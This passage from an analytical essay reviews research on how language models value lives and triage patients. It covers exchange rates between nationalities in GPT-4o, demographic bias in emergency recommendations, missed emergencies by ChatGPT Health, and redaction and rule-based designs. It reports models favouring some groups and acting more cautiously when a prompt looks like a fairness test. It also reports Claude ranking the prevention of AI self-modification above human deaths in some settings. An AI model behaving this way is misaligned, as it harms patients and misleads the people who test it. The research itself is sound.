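For each country, they then fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their curves give the same utility. If both curves have the same *a*, one life in country X is worth e^((b_X − b_Y)/a) lives in country Y.

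When the researchers applied this method to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one Japanese life had about the same utility as ten American lives, and one atheist life had about the same utility as ten Christian lives. The model's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages of code.

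The exact rates are less robust than the order of the countries, partly because the rate grows exponentially with the gap between the curves. Halving that gap would reduce a rate of ten to about three.

Whether the model is forced to choose matters even more. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with that option in the middle. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found something similar on other questions about values. When 24 models could answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended, between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral. Bigman and Gray found that people also change their answers about automated cars when given such an option.

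The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o would treat people equally. It may have learned that "no preference" is the expected reply to a question about nationality. A hospital with two patients and one bed can't use that reply unless it has a rule for breaking ties, such as a lottery. If it has no such rule and asks the model to pick one patient, the forced choices may predict the model's pick better than the neutral answers do.

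In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 50 outcomes. They asked each question alone and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For Claude the figure was 3.68. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article.

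These rates come from models writing school essays, so they can't be assumed to apply to a model that advises a hospital. Their instability is still a problem for a hospital, because a test that finds fair treatment in one setting gives little assurance about another.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether the rankings affect anything else a model does. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, ranked lives by nationality and religion consistently enough for the fitted utilities to predict well over 90% of new choices, on average. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges, also language models, preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the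 models to try hard produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time.

These models don't seem to work harder for people whose lives they rank higher. That is somewhat reassuring for a model that writes grant proposals, but much less so for triage, where the task is to choose between people.

The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but reports their answers about which countries they trust and whose influence they would welcome. Those answers can't be used to calculate how much the models value lives, since someone can distrust a government without valuing its citizens less.

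Other researchers have given language models the dilemmas that the Moral Machine website gave to people. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) tested ChatGPT and other chatbots, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) did so on a larger scale. Such tests can show which features of a person change a model's choice, but it is unclear what a good result would be. The human participants favoured high-status characters over low-status ones, so a model that matched them would do the same, and German law would forbid a car to act on its answers. The original scenarios also forced a choice, which is a weakness they share with the questions about countries.

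### The same symptoms with a different description

A hospital is more likely to ask a model how urgent a patient's case is than to ask it to compare nationalities. To test the model's answers for bias, researchers keep every clinical fact in a case the same and change only the social description of the patient. If the answers then differ systematically, the description must be the reason.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. When the text described a patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+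 subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified them.

These errors disadvantage different people. A homeless patient whom the model sends to urgent care may see a doctor before someone equally ill, but an unnecessary invasive procedure could injure her.

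*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance in three Chinese models. One of them, Qwen, recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication.

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on emergency triage. They made 12 versions of each real patient record, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial categories, for a total of 2,280 cases. Each model rated the urgency of every case on a five-level scale. The ratings differed by sex, and the difference was larger in some racial groups than in others. Although sex can be medically relevant, Lee and colleagues counted any change in rating as bias because the American triage guidelines don't set separate rules by sex or race. The models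 were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

The most accurate method in the same study could add another bias. It gave the model 40 similar past cases with the urgency levels staff had assigned. On records from one American hospital, this raised agreement with the nurses from 57% to 68%. The examples help because hospitals differ in how they triage and rarely write all their rules down. But if the nurses tended to underestimate women's pain, the model would copy that bias and be scored as more accurate for it.

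### How bad is a missed emergency?

Even a model that treated every group alike would need a threshold for calling a case an emergency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a consumer service that OpenAI released in early 2026. The service missed more than half of the emergencies in the test and told some patients with life-threatening complications of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

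Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that much of the service's problem was an unstated value choice rather than a lack of medical knowledge. They asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. As with triage tags, the right threshold for sending a patient to hospital depends on how bad a missed emergency is relative to an unnecessary visit. A patient with a 20% chance of needing emergency care should go if a missed emergency is ten times as bad, but not if the two errors are equally bad.

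The models were good at estimating who was more likely to need emergency care. Given one patient who needed it and one who didn't, the four main models gave the first a higher probability at least 95% of the time. Their recommendations varied much more. The cases included 64 clear emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. ChatGPT Health identified 48% of the emergencies and unnecessarily recommended hospital for about 10% of the non-emergencies. The other models identified 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms for 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies.

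Which result is better depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit. A model at the worse end of both ranges would miss about 4 emergencies and cause about 143 unnecessary visits, while ChatGPT Health missed about 33 and caused about 51. ChatGPT Health does better only if a missed emergency is less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which few doctors would accept.

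A sentence in the model's instructions can change the ratio. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. But a different ratio can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's failures, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. More capable GPT and DeepSeek models followed the instruction closely, Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, and the smallest models hardly changed unless they could reason before answering.

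A hospital that states a ratio can publish it and is accountable for it if patients object. Without a stated ratio, the model still applies one, which varied widely between the models in this study and even between reasoning settings of the same model. The hospital is then responsible for a value choice that both it and the developer may be unaware of.

### Hiding who the patient is

The easiest remedy for bias is to tell the model to ignore race, sex, income and similar features. Such instructions appear to reduce some social bias in clinical advice, but the effect depends on the model, and differences remain. That isn't surprising if models don't reliably follow even a simple instruction about costs. An inspector can confirm that a hospital gave the instruction, but only tests like those of Lee and colleagues can show whether the model treats patients equally.

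A stronger remedy is to delete personal details before the model reads the text. An inspector can see what the software has removed, and the model can't react to the deleted words. But the remaining words can carry the same information. A street name can suggest income, and so can a nurse's phrase such as "brought in from the shelter". Some details may also matter for treatment. In the note about the Spanish-speaking woman, the software can easily delete "no fixed address", but whoever treats her may need to know her language.

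A language model can also associate a diagnosis with a race. Lee and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 had to describe a typical patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and described a Black patient 97% of the time. Deleting the patient's race from a record that mentions sarcoidosis may therefore do little to remove the association. Deleting the diagnosis as well would hide a medical fact, and deleting the patient's sex could hide a pregnancy.

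Hiding race and gender labels might even make matters worse. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas about a person whose race and gender the models either read on a label or had to work out from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, models turned against that person 4.4 percentage points more often than with the label, but turned in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. The shift persisted when the researchers counted only puzzles the models had solved correctly.

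Their explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful when a question looks like a fairness test, and a label such as "Hispanic woman" makes it look like one. They argue that if the puzzle had instead disturbed the answers in some general way, both rates should have risen. GPT-4o and two other models shifted the other way, in the person's favour. None of the dilemmas involved triage, but patients' records usually reveal identity through clues, so a model that passes a test with explicit labels might do worse on a real ward.

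The tests by Lee and by Omar changed explicit descriptions, so they can't measure this kind of leak. A better test of deletion would remove the personal details from real records, ask a second model to guess each patient's race or income from what was left, and check whether the first model's urgency ratings still varied with the guesses. No published test seems to have done this for triage. The testers would also need the patients' true race and income to judge the guesses, and hospitals face the same difficulty when they try to correct an unequal effect.

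### A model that reads and a rule that decides

Hospitals could also limit the model to filling in a short form from the ambulance note. A fixed, published rule such as START or the Sacco score would then set the patient's priority. The rule's writers would be responsible for its value choices, and the software's supplier for misreadings.

Yamin and colleagues tested a looser version, in which the model estimates the probability of an emergency and a threshold set outside the model determines the decision. They chose the threshold that gave the lowest total penalty for errors on cases doctors had already reviewed. This helps even when the model's probabilities are too high or too low, as long as it ranks patients correctly. It also expresses the value judgment as a number that anyone can read. But the model still bases the probability on the whole text, so if the description of a homeless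 patient makes it underestimate the illness, the probability will be too low before the threshold is applied.

A form with only vital signs leaves less room for this. The breathing rate in the note is 8, whoever the patient is, and anyone can compare the form with the note. But some entries still require interpretation. If the model mistook the woman's Spanish for confusion and recorded that she couldn't obey commands, although she squeezed the medic's hand, START would give her a red tag instead of a yellow one, raising her priority. Under the Sacco score, the same mistake could lower her priority. If it reduced her response score to three points, her total would fall from 7 to 6 and her estimated chance of survival from 54% to under 40%.

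Missing measurements are a bigger danger. If the note doesn't give a pulse, a model might fill in a guess, and that guess could depend on the patient's age or background. The form should therefore allow "not recorded", and the rule should send such cases to a person.

This design is easy to test because the correct entries are in the text. A hospital could change the race, sex and address in a thousand notes and count how often any entry on the form changed. This would be much simpler than finding out whether a model's overall judgment is fair, but no such test appears to have been published for triage.

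However, the rule misses anything the form leaves out, such as a swelling abdomen that a good language model would flag as a sign of internal bleeding. Hospitals could let the model raise an alarm in such cases but not lower anyone's priority. The alarms could still be biased and would lengthen other patients' waits, but each would come with a medical reason that a doctor could check.

### Fitting the software to a decision-maker

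DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, takes the opposite approach. It aims to build software that decides as a trusted human would in situations such as battlefield triage, where experts disagree and there may be no right answer. The software is meant to have values, which its designers try to match to those of a chosen person.

To align a model with a person's values, researchers have to describe those values in a form that software can use. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides a set of triage scenarios based partly on interviews with triage experts. Each possible answer is labeled as fitting a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. A model passes if it picks the answer that fits its assigned level. *ALIGN* (2025), which adjusts the model through its prompt, lists six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing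 care, moral desert and utilitarianism.

In one of its examples, a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both injured, the thief more seriously. The unadjusted model selects the thief for treatment first. With moral desert set high, it selects the other person first, and its output gives that person's greater "moral merit" as the reason. The high setting ranks people by past conduct, whereas START sends the wounded gunman to hospital before the woman he shot. Germany's short-lived triage law, which allowed doctors to compare only patients' chances of surviving, would have forbidden the high setting in a hospital.

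An advantage of the design is its openness. Some medics probably treat thieves last, and nobody records it. If the software has a setting for moral desert, an inspector can see it, and a hospital or an army can fix it at zero. But the setting also makes the abuse described earlier much easier.

A label such as "high moral desert" is also much less precise than a cost ratio, because it doesn't specify how much more serious the thief's injuries must be for him to be treated first. Most of the scenarios test one attribute at a time, so a good score on them is weak evidence of what a model will do when fairness and utilitarianism conflict. A medic's answers to a few dozen invented cases may not settle that either.

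Responsibility for the software's decision is hard to assign. The medic whose values the software copies didn't make the decision, and may never have considered a case like it. The commander who chose that medic as the model and whoever approved the settings seem more responsible. The thief's family could argue that a published rule is wrong, but with fitted software they would also have to ask whose values it followed, whether it had copied them correctly, and why that person's view of thieves should have decided the matter.
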